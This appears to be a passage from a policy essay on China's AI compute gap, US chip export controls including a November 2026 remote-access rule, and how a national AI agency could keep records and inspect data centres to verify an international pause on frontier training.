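In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They counted its cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power its computers could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. The site has the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it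 to remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

National totals of computing power exaggerate the advantage of any single developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns that China could concentrate enough computing power in one company to match an American company. If the United States has nine units of computing power to China's one, and six American developers share the nine equally, each has 1.5. A Chinese developer that received all of China's computing power would then have two-thirds as much as each American developer, even though China has only a ninth as much as the United States.

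The advantage also depends on export policy, which has changed direction repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing some chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them almost automatically, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 sites like Huawei's.

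In November the government tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
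- The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which about 760 H100s would reach. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

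The rule also formally removed most of a January 2025 regulation that had created an export category for model weights, so protecting weights depends more on the security rules an AI agency can write. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the new restrictions could cause China to lag by up to nine months.

If the chip rule works, a safety delay at home puts less of the American lead at risk. But an AI agency cannot count on the rule, because other officials control it. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. A president could trade chip licences for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs, just after the agency ordered a halt on the assumption that China would stay short of chips. The statute could require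 the export office to warn the agency and Congress before relaxing a control, and to estimate how much the change would shorten the American lead.

The need for chips also makes it harder for developers to move abroad to escape regulation. A company can register an office in another country in a day, but building a frontier data centre there takes years and many licensed chips. The government could allow chip exports to a developer's foreign sites only if the developer follows the safety rules. The statute should also apply to American developers wherever they train their models, so that they have the same duties in Abu Dhabi as at home. Researchers are harder to keep, as Pedersen's move to Cambridge shows, and strict rules with no clear way to comply would drive more of them away.

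### What a national agency adds to an agreement between states

If China also stopped for 90 days, neither country would lose ground to the other. The Chinese government has some reason to consider this. Its safety guidance discusses AI systems escaping human control, and in November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a promise to stop training models is much harder to check, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

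The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Nuclear safeguards work better because they begin with national records. A country that accepts full safeguards has to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare those accounts with what they find at its sites. Without them, the inspectors would have to compile an inventory themselves at every plant.

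A national AI agency could keep similar records by requiring developers to log where their chips are, when each large training run begins and ends, and which models their researchers use. During a halt, its staff could seal or monitor the machines, then show foreign inspectors the logs and let them check a sample. Even without a treaty, it could warn a foreign regulator about a dangerous fault within hours. Most importantly, it could order its own developers to keep a promise their government made. A government without such an agency can sign an agreement but has little idea whether its companies are following it.

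Outside observation is a poor substitute. Cottier and Bye could see cooling fans turning at the site in Inner Mongolia, but their 90 per cent range for its computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Satellite images cannot show whether those chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses rented computing power without a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies record who their clients are. Those records would help an agency verify a Chinese halt and enforce the chip rule, but they would cover only chips outside China.

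The agency cannot inspect a data centre in another country without that government's consent, and a hidden site would not appear in anyone's records. Inspectors who can see enough to verify a halt might also see enough to steal a model, so both governments would want to limit what the inspectors may copy. The agency also cannot stop its own president from abandoning the agreement.

The agency also has little to offer a reluctant rival. Other departments control chips, tariffs and sanctions, and they disagree about how to use them. Anthropic argues that engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed if America first secures its lead in computing power. Securing that lead would also weaken Anthropic's competitors, and China might treat tighter chip controls as a reason to refuse talks and build its own chips faster. Even if both governments agreed to halt development, an American inspector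 could confirm only that developers in America had stopped. China would need an inspectorate with similar powers over its own developers, and each country would need some way to check the other's.
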